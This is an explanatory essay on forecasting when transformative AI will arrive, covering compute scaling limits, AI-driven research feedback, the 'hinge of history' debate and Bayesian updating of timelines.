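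Lifland accepted some of the criticisms, and the team later replaced the model. But he and Kokotajlo had a reason other than the fit to expect acceleration. Someone who can manage a month-long project may need few new skills for a year-long one, and an AI that beats humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. If that is right, the horizon must at some point grow faster than any exponential. The argument doesn't establish when this would happen, or support a figure of 10%.

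The fall in the doubling time from seven months to about four is consistent with either continuing acceleration or a one-time shift to a steeper exponential, which training models to reason could have caused.

Growth can quickly stop following such a curve. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of population figures and calculated that the world's population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. The population growth rate peaked within the decade and has been falling since.

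### The case for a temporary burst

Since the curve can't show whether the pace will last, forecasters look at what drives it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that AI was in the middle of a one-time scale-up. Companies had gone from spending very little on training a model to spending enormous sums, moved from general-purpose chips to chips designed for AI, and made the easiest improvements in algorithms. He thought none of this could happen again on the same scale, so transformative AI would probably come this decade or else take much longer.

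The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made a similar argument in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), although he was much more sceptical about the systems of the time. Training compute had been growing more than fourfold a year, and he thought that limits on chips, power and money would end this growth by about 2030. After that, progress would have to come mainly from algorithms, and the yearly chance of AGI would fall sharply. Benjamin Todd, a founder of 80,000 Hours, also argued in *The case for AGI by 2030* (2025) that either AGI would arrive by about 2030 or progress would slow, adding that the AI research workforce couldn't keep growing at its recent rate.

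Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) estimated that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations would be feasible by 2030, and that electricity and chip manufacturing would be the tightest constraints. Such a run would use about 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4, or roughly seven years of fourfold annual growth from 2023.

Growth in compute could slow before it hits any physical limit. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* points out that investors rarely commit to a thousandfold expansion at once. They prefer steps of perhaps tenfold, checking the returns before each one, and larger projects take longer to build. At fivefold growth a year, a tenfold step takes 17 months. If the step takes two years, yearly growth falls to 3.2-fold; if three, to 2.2-fold. In Epoch AI's *AI in 2040*, a recorded conversation, one speaker expects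 fivefold growth to slow within about two years and suspects it is already below that rate. Ord expects appreciable slowing from 2027, partly because some of the early growth came from redirecting existing chip production to AI.

### What has happened to spending and compute

Investment hasn't slowed so far. Aschenbrenner thought that total AI investment could pass $1 trillion a year by 2027. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, those four companies planned to raise their capital spending by 77%, from $410 billion in 2025, when Patel and Todd were writing, to $725 billion in 2026. Aschenbrenner's figure is therefore within reach if most of that money goes to AI.

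The burst can't last long, because four more years of the same growth would bring the four companies' spending to about $7 trillion in 2030, more than a fifth of what the American economy now produces in a year. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, reportedly sought the same sum for AI infrastructure in early 2024, and Epoch AI says investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief.

Compute is harder to track than spending. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year. But it notes that there is little data on the compute used to train individual models since 2024, so outsiders can't check whether the largest training runs are still growing four- or fivefold a year. Local opposition to data centres has become a visible constraint, with at least 20 American projects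 cancelled in the first three months of 2026. Projects cancelled over the past three years total $85 billion, about an eighth of what the four companies planned to spend in 2026 alone.

### From slower compute to slower progress

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much a slowdown in compute growth would delay AI. It assumes that a system's time horizon depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms, and that efficiency improves through experiments, which also need compute. Both time horizons and compute grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. Under these assumptions, the two growth rates must be proportional, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves that of the time horizon.

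Part of this theory has been tested on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families of models, whose members differ in size but share the same algorithms. Within each family, horizons rose with compute roughly as the theory requires, though the rise flattened somewhat among the largest models. OpenAI's spending projections imply a slowdown from about 2028. Under those projections, AI would reach a one-month horizon at a 50% success rate in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At an 80% success rate, the delay would be seven years. More demanding thresholds are delayed longer because more of the progress needed to reach them falls in the slow period.

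The theory rests on six years in which time horizons and compute both grew at steady exponential rates, but the number of AI researchers was also growing quickly. Whitfill and colleagues show that their result holds if labour growth slows along with compute growth, but not if AI systems take over the research and labour keeps growing. Later events also don't fit the theory well. A fall in the horizon's doubling time from seven months to four is a 75% rise in its growth rate. Strict proportionality would require the growth rate of compute to have risen by 75% as well, and there is no sign of that in Epoch AI's comments.

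The faster pace also changes which milestones a slowdown would affect. If horizons double every four months, they would reach a work-month before OpenAI's projected slowdown begins. At that pace they would not reach a 40-year career until 2030, after the slowdown has begun, so the slowdown would delay that milestone.

### What a closing window does to a forecast

Suppose one forecaster accepts the argument from limited growth and gives transformative AI a 10% chance in each year from 2027 to 2030, and 3% a year afterwards. Another, who doesn't believe the chance is higher in those four years, gives it a constant 5.05% a year.

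| Chance of transformative AI | 10% a year, then 3% | Constant 5.05% a year |
|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2030 | 34% | 19% |
| By the end of 2036 | 45% | 40% |
| By the end of 2040 | 52% | 52% |
| From 2031 to 2040, if it hasn't arrived by 2030 | 26% | 40% |

The two forecasters' median dates for transformative AI are 2039 and 2040, but the first thinks it is nearly twice as likely to arrive by 2030 as the second does. If 2030 passes without it, the first will give it a lower chance of arriving in the following decade than the second will.

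The drop from 10% to 3% corresponds to growth in compute slowing from fivefold a year to about 1.6-fold, if every tenfold increase in compute has the same chance of producing transformative AI. Chips that improved by 40% a year and budgets that grew by 14% a year would sustain the slower rate.

However, this calculation assumes, as Davidson's method does, that the chance of success depends on *increases* in compute. A company that stops expanding its data centres can still run experiments in the ones it has. If each experiment has its own small chance of producing the missing idea, the yearly chance depends on how many experiments researchers run, and that number would be higher in 2031 than ever before. The hazard would then level off after 2030 instead of collapsing. People who expect a collapse need to believe that researchers fairly quickly use up the ideas within reach at any given scale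 of compute.

The argument also doesn't determine how high the hazard is while the window lasts. Patel and Aschenbrenner agree about the hazard's shape but disagree strongly about how close AI is. A forecaster who lowered the 10% to 2% and the 3% to 0.6% would keep the same shape but get only an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Human labour and compute may stop growing so fast, but AI systems might take over AI research. They would then build better successors, which could keep progress going or even accelerate it. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this feedback would be strong enough to sustain an acceleration without any growth in human labour or compute.

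Algorithmic progress can be measured by how much less compute developers need to reach a given level of ability. By rough estimates, both this efficiency and total research effort have recently tripled each year. As ideas get harder to find, research effort must therefore double each time efficiency doubles to keep the pace steady. Doubling efficiency is also estimated to add about 4.5 points to a model's score on Epoch AI's capability index. Acceleration sustains itself if those 4.5 points make AI useful enough to more than double research effort, which requires each point to increase that effort by about 15%.

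The actual figure seems to be lower. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released with the company's first coding agent in February 2025. In a survey, Anthropic's staff reported that a more recent model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them four times as productive. Even if that were true, which Cunningham and colleagues doubt, a fourfold gain over 16 points is only about 9% per point. A doubling in efficiency would then raise research effort by less than half, and progress would slow unless companies added more people or chips.

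This result is sensitive to numbers that nobody outside the companies knows well. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year. Using that instead of the threefold figure lowers the threshold from 15% to about 7%, which is below the 9%. But if AI has only doubled productivity, which is the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers, the gain is about 4% a point, below either threshold. The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing.

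A feedback loop that can't sustain itself can still speed up progress. If its strength stayed constant at 9% per point, the same equations imply that algorithmic progress would eventually be more than twice as fast as growth in people and chips could make it alone. But the loop only multiplies the effect of that growth, so progress slows when growth in people and chips slows.

The feedback could also speed up progress only briefly. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the resources. If AI can improve only one of them, it can at most halve the total. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as making existing software run faster, and less where a test requires training a large new model. So AI progress might accelerate in mathematics and code but not in the broader work that would make AI transformative.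 A shortage of compute for experiments or of good data could also weaken the feedback.

Forecasts of an acceleration vary widely. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster 8%, that growth in effective compute, which combines hardware and algorithms, would triple by 2029. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor without help would exist by the end of 2028. Such a system might not produce the acceleration in the METR question, because Cunningham and colleagues show that the acceleration from even full automation can fade if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises quickly enough.

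### Uncertainty inside an explosion

If the feedback did become self-sustaining, the date of its climax might become only partly clear as it approached. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) found this in a simple model, described in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*. In the model, improvements arrive at random, each one multiplies the ability of AI, and greater ability makes the next improvement come sooner on average. If the feedback is strong enough, infinitely many improvements fit into a finite time. Li and colleagues call the end of that time the explosion, and treat it as a feature of the idealised model, not as a prediction.

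In one illustration, each improvement doubles AI's ability, and the wait for the next improvement is on average about 76% as long as the one before. The expected time left until the explosion is always 4.2 times the expected wait for the next improvement.

| Expected wait for the next doubling | Expected time left | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 months | 19 months | 10 to 32 months |
| 1 month | 4.2 months | 2.1 to 7.1 months |
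| 1 week | 4.2 weeks | 2.1 to 7.1 weeks |

With each improvement, the forecast range narrows in months but stays just as wide in proportion to the time left, even though the forecaster knows exactly how the process works. The range given by Gott's rule also stays in proportion to the time left, but it widens in months as the wait goes on.

Real forecasters don't know how strong the feedback is, which adds far more uncertainty. Li and colleagues took a published range of estimates for its strength, which gives a 74% chance of an explosion. If one happens, the median wait is about 17 months, but there is a 15% chance that it takes more than five years and a 7% chance of more than ten. The average wait is infinite, because feedback only just strong enough to cause an explosion can take almost any length of time to do so.

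They also calculated how soon an observer could tell an acceleration from steady exponential growth, assuming the observer had a complete record of improvements and knew exactly what an acceleration would look like. If each improvement is 5%, their approximate formula shows that the observer needs about 45 of them to reach a 5% error rate, which leaves roughly 43% of the expected time. If each improvement is a doubling, the observer needs about eight, which leaves only about 11%, or two months of the original 19. Forecasters who see only occasional model releases and don't know what pattern to look for would presumably need longer.

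Small changes to the model can remove the explosion. If developers need a fixed time to put each improvement to use, however short, ability never becomes infinite, though it still grows faster than exponentially. With a delay of three months, the logarithm of ability eventually doubles about every six months, so the delay may matter little for forecasting.

### Putting the two arguments together

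The limited window and the feedback loop both put extra probability on the next few years, but the hazard later falls under the window and rises under the feedback loop. Suppose a forecaster gives the feedback loop a 30% chance of taking over before compute growth slows. If it does, the hazard is 10% a year in 2027 and 2028 and 25% a year from then on. In the other 70% of cases, the hazard follows the earlier window, at 10% a year until 2030 and 3% afterwards.

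The chance of transformative AI is then 40% by 2030 and 65% by 2040. If 2030 passes without it, the forecaster should lower the probability of the feedback loop from 30% to 23%. Even so, the chance of transformative AI in the following ten years is 42%, compared with 26% for someone who believes only in the window. A constant hazard gives 40%, so a fairly modest belief in feedback is enough to cancel the prediction that AI will arrive either this decade or much later.

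## The argument that our own time is unlikely to be special

A forecaster who gives transformative AI a 65% chance by 2040 thinks that one of the largest changes in human history will probably happen within fifteen years. Many people distrust such a claim before they look at any evidence about AI, because it seems too great a coincidence that they should be alive to see it. Their suspicion amounts to an argument with four premises:

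1. Human history, past and future, may contain an enormous number of centuries.
2. Very few of them can contain the most consequential transition.
3. Without specific evidence, we should think our own century no likelier than any other to be one of those few.
4. A forecast of transformative AI soon implies that ours probably is.

If all four are true, such a forecast needs very strong evidence.

The fourth premise is weaker than it looks, because AI would be transformative by Ord's criteria if it doubled the rate of technological progress, and a later century could still bring something bigger. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky separates the chance that transformative AI arrives this century from the chance that this is the most important century. He gave transformative AI about a two-thirds chance of arriving this century. If it did, he saw at least a 50% chance that humans would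 soon stop being the main force in world events, and then at least a 50% chance that whatever replaced them could build a stable, galaxy-wide civilisation. Multiplying the three figures gives about 17%. Someone who thinks 17% is too high a chance that this is the most important century could lower either of the last two estimates without changing the estimate for transformative AI.

### MacAskill's prior

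The Oxford philosopher William MacAskill set out the best-known version of the argument in a 2019 forum post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, and revised it for a book chapter, *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020). He calls a time influential if an altruist can expect a given amount of resources to do unusually more good when spent then than at other times. He was asking whether altruists should spend their money now or invest it for people who could use it better later.

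In the post, he supposed that civilisation has a 0.01% chance of lasting a trillion years, roughly until stars stop forming. That possibility alone adds a million centuries to the expected length of the future. If each century is equally likely to be the most influential, ours has a 1 in a million chance. If the most influential century must fall in the first tenth of history, the chance rises to 1 in 100,000.

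In the chapter, MacAskill counts people instead. He uses the *self-sampling assumption*, under which you reason as if you were picked at random from everyone who will ever live. If 100 trillion people are still to come, the chance that we are among the million most influential is 1 in 100 million.

People often rightly believe things that had a tiny prior probability. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a chance of about 1 in 10⁶⁸, yet you believe the order you see. But if the cards came out in perfect order, you would suspect that nobody had shuffled them. MacAskill thinks the claim to live at the hinge of history is "fishy" in the same way, because bad reasoning could plausibly explain why we believe it. Present events are more vivid than future ones, and people who worry about extinction would like others to worry too. The Chinese philosopher Li Si made a similar claim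 about his own time more than two thousand years ago, when he urged his ruler to unify the world in "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

MacAskill then estimates the strength of the evidence by its *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more likely we would be to see the evidence if the claim were true than if it were false. A good medical trial that just reaches statistical significance has a ratio of around 3, and statisticians call a ratio of 100 decisive. Raising a probability from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 takes a ratio of about 10,000.

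He guesses that about one ordinary century in a hundred would give the people living in it apparent evidence that they were at the hinge of history. Possible examples include the centuries of the births of the great religions, the Reformation and the world wars. Apparent evidence today therefore has a likelihood ratio of at most 100, which raises a prior of 1 in 100,000 to only about 1 in 1,000. In 2019 he put the probability that this century is the hinge at between 0.1% and 1%, an estimate he called very unstable.

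### Events that can happen only once

Ord replied in the discussion under MacAskill's post that the argument depends mostly on its prior, and that the prior is wrong. Some of the events that would make a century decisive, such as extinction or one group permanently imposing its values, can happen only once. If such an event has the same chance in every century until it happens, it is more likely to happen in an early century than a late one, because it can happen in a late century only if it hasn't happened before.

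Suppose the chance is 1% a century.

| Century | Chance the event comes then, at 1% a century | Chance if a million centuries are equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1% | 0.0001% |
| 100th | 0.37% | 0.0001% |
| 500th | 0.007% | 0.0001% |
| 1,000th | 0.00004% | 0.0001% |

The first hundred centuries together get 63% of the probability in the middle column but only 0.01% in the last column. MacAskill's assumption also makes the hazard rate behave in a way that is hard to justify. If the event hasn't happened after 2,000 centuries, its chance of happening in the next century is 1 in 998,000, and this chance rises slowly until it reaches 100% in the final century.

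Nobody knows the true chance of a decisive event per century, so Ord estimates it with Laplace's rule. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries without one, which gives a chance of about 1 in 2,000 for this century. The prior he prefers, which favours very high and very low hazard rates, gives 1 in 4,000. But he would rather count people than centuries. About a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, so he treats the coming century as equivalent to a twentieth of human history so far. That gives a 5% chance, or 2.5% with his preferred prior, thousands of times higher than MacAskill's. Ord uses this estimate to show that MacAskill's conclusion doesn't hold under a reasonable alternative, though he doesn't insist that his number is right.

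MacAskill answered that Ord's rule gives absurd results for other superlatives. The first person ever to live would have to give herself a 50% chance of being the strongest person ever, even if she knew that billions would follow. If there were only ever three people, their chances of being the most influential would add up to 75%, although one of them must be. The rule also gives the same probability to fascist values winning permanently as to some set of values winning permanently.

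Ord agreed that the rule doesn't suit strength or beauty. He would use it where one occurrence rules out later ones, or where nobody has any idea how many people there will be. For overlapping events, he would first decide how long each would take to have a 50% chance of happening. Davidson's first-trial probability serves much the same purpose. Ord also thought that MacAskill's method proves too much, since it implies almost no chance of extinction in the next century, no matter what weapons the world has.

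Another commenter explained why Ord and MacAskill could both be right. The first year in which anyone is called Steve probably comes early in the history of the name, but the year with the most Steves could come at any time. MacAskill wanted to know when money would do the most good, which is like asking which year has the most Steves. A forecaster who wants a date for transformative AI is asking when something will first happen, and so should reason more like Ord.

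Ord's rule doesn't fit the past especially well either. According to a further comment, MacAskill's kind of prior would have given far too low a chance that life would reach the Moon within humanity's first million years, while Ord's kind would typically have given too low a chance that life would take as long as it did to get there.

### The chance of a short future

In his chapter, MacAskill considers whether we are among the most influential people in a civilisation that will one day settle the stars. Andreas Mogensen objected to this formulation in *The hinge of history hypothesis* (2022). People who call our time the hinge of history usually mean that humanity might not survive it, but if MacAskill's version were true, humanity would be sure to survive, and there would be no urgent need to prevent extinction.

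Mogensen therefore treats the size of the future population as unknown. If the population is N million, the chance of being among the million most influential people is 1/N. The overall chance is the average of 1/N across all the possibilities, written E(1/N). This can be far larger than 1/E(N), which is one divided by the average population in millions.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the present generation, which he puts at 7.7 billion people, is the last. This possibility alone contributes 0.1 × 1/7,700, or about 1 in 77,000. MacAskill had calculated 1 in a million trillion for a future with a trillion trillion people, which is thirteen orders of magnitude lower.

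All of the extra probability comes from futures in which humanity soon dies out. The correction therefore strengthens the case of people who expect AI to cause extinction, but not of people who expect it to start a vast civilisation, because if the future is vast, our chance of being among the most influential people is as small as before.

MacAskill's second argument doesn't depend on the prior. People's influence has grown over the centuries as they have learned more, so it will probably keep growing after us. Mogensen replies that this would make us the most influential people so far, out of at least 100 billion. The self-sampling assumption makes that very unlikely too.

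### Evidence that our era is unusual

Karnofsky gave this century a 15–30% chance of being the most important ever, and he tested that figure against several priors. If humanity's future is about as long as its past, the prior is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, depending on when one starts counting humans. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, the prior is below 1 in 10 million. He says this argument is close to what was once his biggest doubt.

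He answers that the longer the future is, the earlier in history we must be living. Civilisation is only about 10,000 years old, and people have already built computers and begun to explore the solar system. He finds it reasonable to give humanity a 10% chance of launching a galaxy-wide civilisation within the next 100 centuries, which gives each of those centuries about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the crucial one. He acknowledges that this is still roughly a hundred times lower than his own forecast.

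More evidence comes from economic growth. In *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky supposes that the world economy keeps growing by 2% a year. After 8,200 years it would be about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size, but the galaxy probably has fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's. Some readers objected that people could keep getting richer without using more material. In *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, Karnofsky grants that such an economy is imaginable, but only after changes far greater than any in history.

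If growth has to slow, ours is probably one of the 80 or so fastest-growing centuries there will ever be. Scientific discoveries seem equally concentrated in time. Isaac Asimov's chronology of discoveries starts in 4 million BC, and 553 of its 654 pages cover the years after 1500, although reference books may favour recent events.

MacAskill thinks rapid growth is the strongest argument that we live at an influential time, because the faster technology advances, the sooner people should reach the most important inventions. But he points out that this gives no reason to choose the present century over another in the next eighty.

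The case for singling out this century depends on growth accelerating. Karnofsky cites one extrapolation of economic history in which growth explodes between 2043 and 2065. But growth has been fairly steady for the last 200 years, which he says makes him especially sceptical of forecasts of transformative AI by 2036.

He also objects more generally that somebody will presumably live in the most important century, and that a way of reasoning is suspect if it would reliably make those people deny it. A supporter of MacAskill could correctly answer that the same reasoning would be right in every other century, but its one mistake would come when being wrong mattered most.

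### How much evidence a small prior needs

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

A prior of 1 in 1,000 means odds of 1 to 999. To reach 50%, a forecaster needs evidence that is 999 times as likely if the transition happens this century as if it doesn't.

| Prior | Where it comes from | Ratio needed for 10% | Ratio needed for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
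| 1 in 100 million | MacAskill, counting people | 11 million | 100 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | MacAskill, counting centuries | 11,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | Karnofsky, allowing for how early we are | 111 | 999 |
| 1 in 160 | An even chance that it falls in one of the 80 fastest-growing centuries | 18 | 159 |
| 1 in 20 | Ord, counting people | 2 | 19 |

A forecaster can't reach a combined likelihood ratio of 999 just by adding more benchmarks, because a model that does well on one test tends to do well on the others. Ten impressive scores may therefore provide little more evidence than one. If the ten pieces of evidence were independent, a ratio of 2 for each would be enough, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

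The evidence also has to be rare in worlds where the transition doesn't come. AI systems that can do a day's skilled programming should be judged against a world in which people invent computers, spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI, and then get stuck, rather than against the expectations of people in 1926. A world that gets stuck might still look much like ours in 2026. If it had a 20% chance of getting this far by now, the progress has a likelihood ratio of at most 5.

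A false alarm about AI can happen even in a century with computers, because one already has. A review of past forecasts that Karnofsky summarises found that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973. Afterwards, few experts seemed to discuss it as a medium-term possibility. He concludes that there was one wave of excessive optimism about transformative AI rather than a long series.

AI progress alone therefore falls far short of the ratio of 999 needed to reach 50%. But the existence of AI research is also evidence, and probably stronger evidence, because few of the centuries in a long history would contain the first decades of a serious attempt to build AGI. Davidson's isolated forecaster, who knows about that attempt but not about what the systems can do, gave AGI a 20% chance by 2100. Moving from 1 in 1,000 to 20% takes a ratio of about 250, which leaves a factor of 4 to reach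 50%. AI progress with a ratio of 5 would be enough.

This calculation depends on Davidson's 20% estimate. With his pessimistic figure of 5%, a ratio of 5 gives a 21% chance of AGI by 2100. The calculation also covers only whether AGI will arrive, not whether it will be the most consequential event in history. Still, using the 1 in 1,000 figure to argue against a forecast of AGI this century leaves out the most relevant fact about the century.

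### MacAskill's later view

By 2025 MacAskill had largely changed his mind. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said he took seriously the idea of human-level AI within three to five years, and of an explosion in AI abilities soon afterwards. He had been informally comparing two ways of forecasting, extrapolating broad trends and reasoning from underlying mechanisms. He said the second had done better at predicting the spread of COVID-19, the timing of the vaccine, the growth of solar power and progress in AI.

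He wished he had kept score more formally. Without a full list of predictions, nobody can tell how many confident arguments about mechanisms failed during the same years. He also acknowledged that superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, don't share many of his new views.

His other reasons have more to do with AI itself. AI systems now do well on tests of machine learning research, the skill they would need to speed up their own development. Like Aschenbrenner, he also thinks the present scale-up of AI investment can happen only once, so he expects unusually fast progress over the next five to ten years. This last reason directly answers his old argument, because a one-time scale-up would make the present decade different from most others.

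### Sampling people instead of years

When Ord switched from counting centuries to counting people, the estimated chance of a decisive event this century rose a hundredfold. Counting only a smaller group of people can raise the estimate much further.

If the total number of people who have ever asked when transformative AI will arrive doubles every five years, and people stop asking once it arrives, then half of them will have asked in the last five years before it arrives. Someone asking in 2026 should therefore give transformative AI an even chance of arriving by 2031. If it arrived in 2076 instead, the total would double ten more times, so a long wait would make us special by placing everyone who has asked so far in the earliest 0.1%.

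The principle that led MacAskill to doubt that we live at the hinge of history now implies a 75% chance of transformative AI within ten years, or two doublings.

This is a small version of the *doomsday argument*, which philosophers usually apply to the whole human race. Suppose that 100 billion people have lived so far, and that the final total will be either 200 billion or 200 trillion. If a forecaster is a random pick from everyone who will ever live, their place in the order of births is a thousand times more likely with the smaller total. If they began with even odds, they should then be 99.9% sure that half of all humans have already been born.

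Many philosophers resist this argument with the *self-indication assumption*, under which your existence is evidence that many people exist. A world with a thousand times as many people starts with a thousand times as much weight, which exactly cancels the shift towards the smaller total and returns the odds to even. The same reasoning applies to the people who ask about AI. Being so early among them counts against 2076, but a world with that many more askers was also more likely to contain you, so your original forecast is unchanged.

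One objection to the self-indication assumption is that it would let a philosopher choose between two theories of the universe without an experiment, simply because one predicts more observers. MacAskill accepts the assumption anyway. He adds that it doesn't settle his own question, because we still have to ask whether we are among the most influential people, however many there turn out to be.

A more basic problem is choosing the reference class, meaning whom or what to count. The table shows what Gott's rule gives for several classes. The second row assumes about 130 million births a year.

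| What is counted | Median time until the count ends | Chance that it ends within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Years since *Homo sapiens* appeared | 200,000 years | 0.005% |
| Human births | 770 years | 1.3% |
| Years since the Dartmouth workshop | 70 years | 12.5% |
| People who ask when AI will arrive | 5 years | 75% |

Every row is based on treating the present as an ordinary point in some span or series, so Caves's objection to using the rule once the age is known applies to each of them. The rows also give estimates for the end of different things. Humans might go on being born long after AI transforms the world, and AI systems or historians might keep discussing the date of its arrival after human forecasters have lost interest. The last row gives the date of transformative AI only if everyone stops asking about that date when the AI arrives.

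Suppose a forecaster has spent years studying when transformative AI will arrive, and a farmer has never thought about it. If each reasons as a typical member of their own group, and AI would end both groups, the forecaster expects it in about 5 years and the farmer in about 770. Even if they share everything they know, including the size of each group, this rule gives them no way to agree. To choose between the two forecasts, they need a reason to expect AI after a certain number of people have asked about it rather than after a certain number have been born. The best candidate is that the number of people asking rises with the amount of research. But then the short forecast comes from the growth of research, which the forecaster would do better to measure directly.

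## Revising a forecast as years pass without transformative AI

A forecast made in 2026 will be out of date by the end of 2027 even if nothing surprising happens, because a year in which transformative AI might have arrived will be over. To correct it, the forecaster removes that year's probability, p, and divides each remaining probability by 1 − p so that the total is 100% again. Someone who gave 2027 a 10% chance and 2028 a 9% chance should give 2028 a 10% chance once 2027 has passed without transformative AI.

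Each year that passes without transformative AI moves the median later, but how far depends on how the forecast spreads probability over future years. Gott's rule, counting from 1956, gives a median of 2096 in 2026 and 2098 in 2027. The table compares it with a forecast of a steady 3% chance a year, and with a forecast that transformative AI is certain to arrive by 2066, with every year until then equally likely.

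| Forecast | Median, seen from 2026 | Median, seen from 2036 | Delay per quiet year | Chance in the next ten years, from 2026 | The same, from 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gott's rule | 2096 | 2116 | 2 years | 12.5% | 11% |
| 3% a year | 2049 | 2059 | 1 year | 26% | 26% |
| Certain by 2066 | 2046 | 2051 | 6 months | 25% | 33% |

For each year that passes without transformative AI, a forecaster using Gott's rule moves the median arrival date two years later, one because a year has passed and one because a longer wait so far suggests a longer wait to come. Under a constant hazard, the expected remaining wait stays the same. If the forecaster assumes that transformative AI will arrive by a fixed date, each year without it raises the probability that it will arrive in the next.

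If h is the hazard rate, the median moves back by

h(today) / h(median date)

years for every quiet year. Under Gott's rule the hazard is 1/70 today and 1/140 in 2096, so the ratio is 2. For someone who expects a burst of progress, with a 10% chance a year until 2030 and 3% afterwards, the ratio is about 3.5. Four quiet years would move that person's median from 2039 to 2053. A date that slips by more than a year each year can therefore come from a perfectly consistent forecast.

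### Shifts that a forecaster can see coming

It may seem irrational to be nearly sure that your forecast will change in one direction and yet not change it now. Joe Carlsmith, who was working on AI risk at Open Philanthropy, explains why it isn't in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). Someone who is 99% sure that a candidate won an election is also 99% sure that the newspaper will raise this to 100%. They can't add the extra 1% in advance, because there is a 1% chance that the paper will lower it to zero. Today's probability only has to equal the average of tomorrow's possible probabilities, weighted by how likely each one is:

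P(A) = P(E) × P(A if E) + P(not E) × P(A if not E)

Here A is the event, such as AGI by the end of 2036, and E is a piece of evidence that may or may not turn up. With a constant hazard of 5% a year, the probability of A at the end of 2026 is 40%. A year later, there is a 95% chance that AGI will not have arrived and the probability will have fallen to 37%, and a 5% chance that AGI will have arrived and the probability will be 100%. The average of the two, weighted by their chances, is still 40%.

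The rule applies to probabilities, and the median is a date, so the median can still drift. The same forecaster is 95% sure that next year's median will be a year later than today's, but has no reason to move it now.

Under the rule, forecasters should not expect their probability to rise or fall on average. Suppose someone gives AGI by 2036 a 10% chance, but would raise this to 40% on seeing an AI system complete a month's work unaided, and thinks there is a 50% chance of seeing that next year. Their probability should already be at least 20%, because half of 40% is 20% even if the other outcome ruled AGI out.

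Carlsmith thinks people break this rule because future evidence doesn't feel real to them. He had expected language models to improve fast, but was still alarmed when he used the new ones. In 2021 he had estimated a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that people would build the sort of AI that could cause one. These estimates implied only about an 8% chance of catastrophe if such AI existed. He realised that facing such AI would frighten him much more than an 8% risk would, and he soon more than doubled his 5% estimate.

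The rule also implies that forecasters should never see more than a 1 in x chance that their probability will later be x times as high. For example, they should never think it more likely than not that their estimate will double.

Within that limit, a probability can rise predictably even if the event probably won't happen. Carlsmith borrows an example from Katja Grace, in which a boat is heading down a river that has an 80% chance of ending in a waterfall. If there is a waterfall, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill the passengers. If there isn't, they will see a sign to that effect a mile ahead. Their risk of death is now 8%, and there is an 80% chance that it will rise to 10% when no sign appears.

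A forecaster who thinks AI progress might stall may see 2027 pass with neither AGI nor a stall. The year without AGI would lower their probability of AGI by 2036, but the continued progress would raise it.

Some readers objected to Carlsmith's suggestion that people should usually expect new evidence to move them towards the truth. One pointed out that if you are predicting where a random walk will end, half of its steps lead away from the final answer. Another argued that repeated shifts in one direction are normal when people are forecasting something that changes slowly, such as interest rates. The pattern is clear in hindsight, but the forecasters couldn't have predicted it because they didn't know how far the change would go. A third reader calculated that, under the rule, a forecaster should give less than a 0.5% chance to moving from 20% to 30% and back ten times.

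Carlsmith warns against enforcing the rule too strictly. Someone pressed for the chance that the next president will be a potato might say 1 in 10⁵⁰ and then correct it to 1 in 10⁴⁰. That change far exceeds the 1-in-x limit, but only because the first number was never a considered belief. He thinks people who discover a bad estimate should admit it and move to a better one, however unlikely their old numbers made the change.

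### How Metaculus's dates have moved

Two Metaculus questions have been open since 2020. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) sets a lower bar than the other, which is about the first "general AI system". The table shows the median forecasts for each.

| Forecast made | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | About 2051 | About 2070 |
| July 2023 | January 2026 | – |
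| February 2025 | October 2027 | July 2032 |
| July 2025 | May 2027 | – |
| August 2025 | April 2027 | – |
| October 2025 | – | June 2033 |
| February 2026 | – | April 2033 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |

The figures for 2020 are approximate. Lifeboat Foundation's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* (2023) reports that the first question's date moved about 25 years earlier, and Ord's essay for Forethought mentions a wait of about 50 years for AGI. The June 2033 median comes from the first question's page (Anthony, 2020), which also displays the second question. The April 2033 median comes from the Longterm Wiki's copy of the second question.

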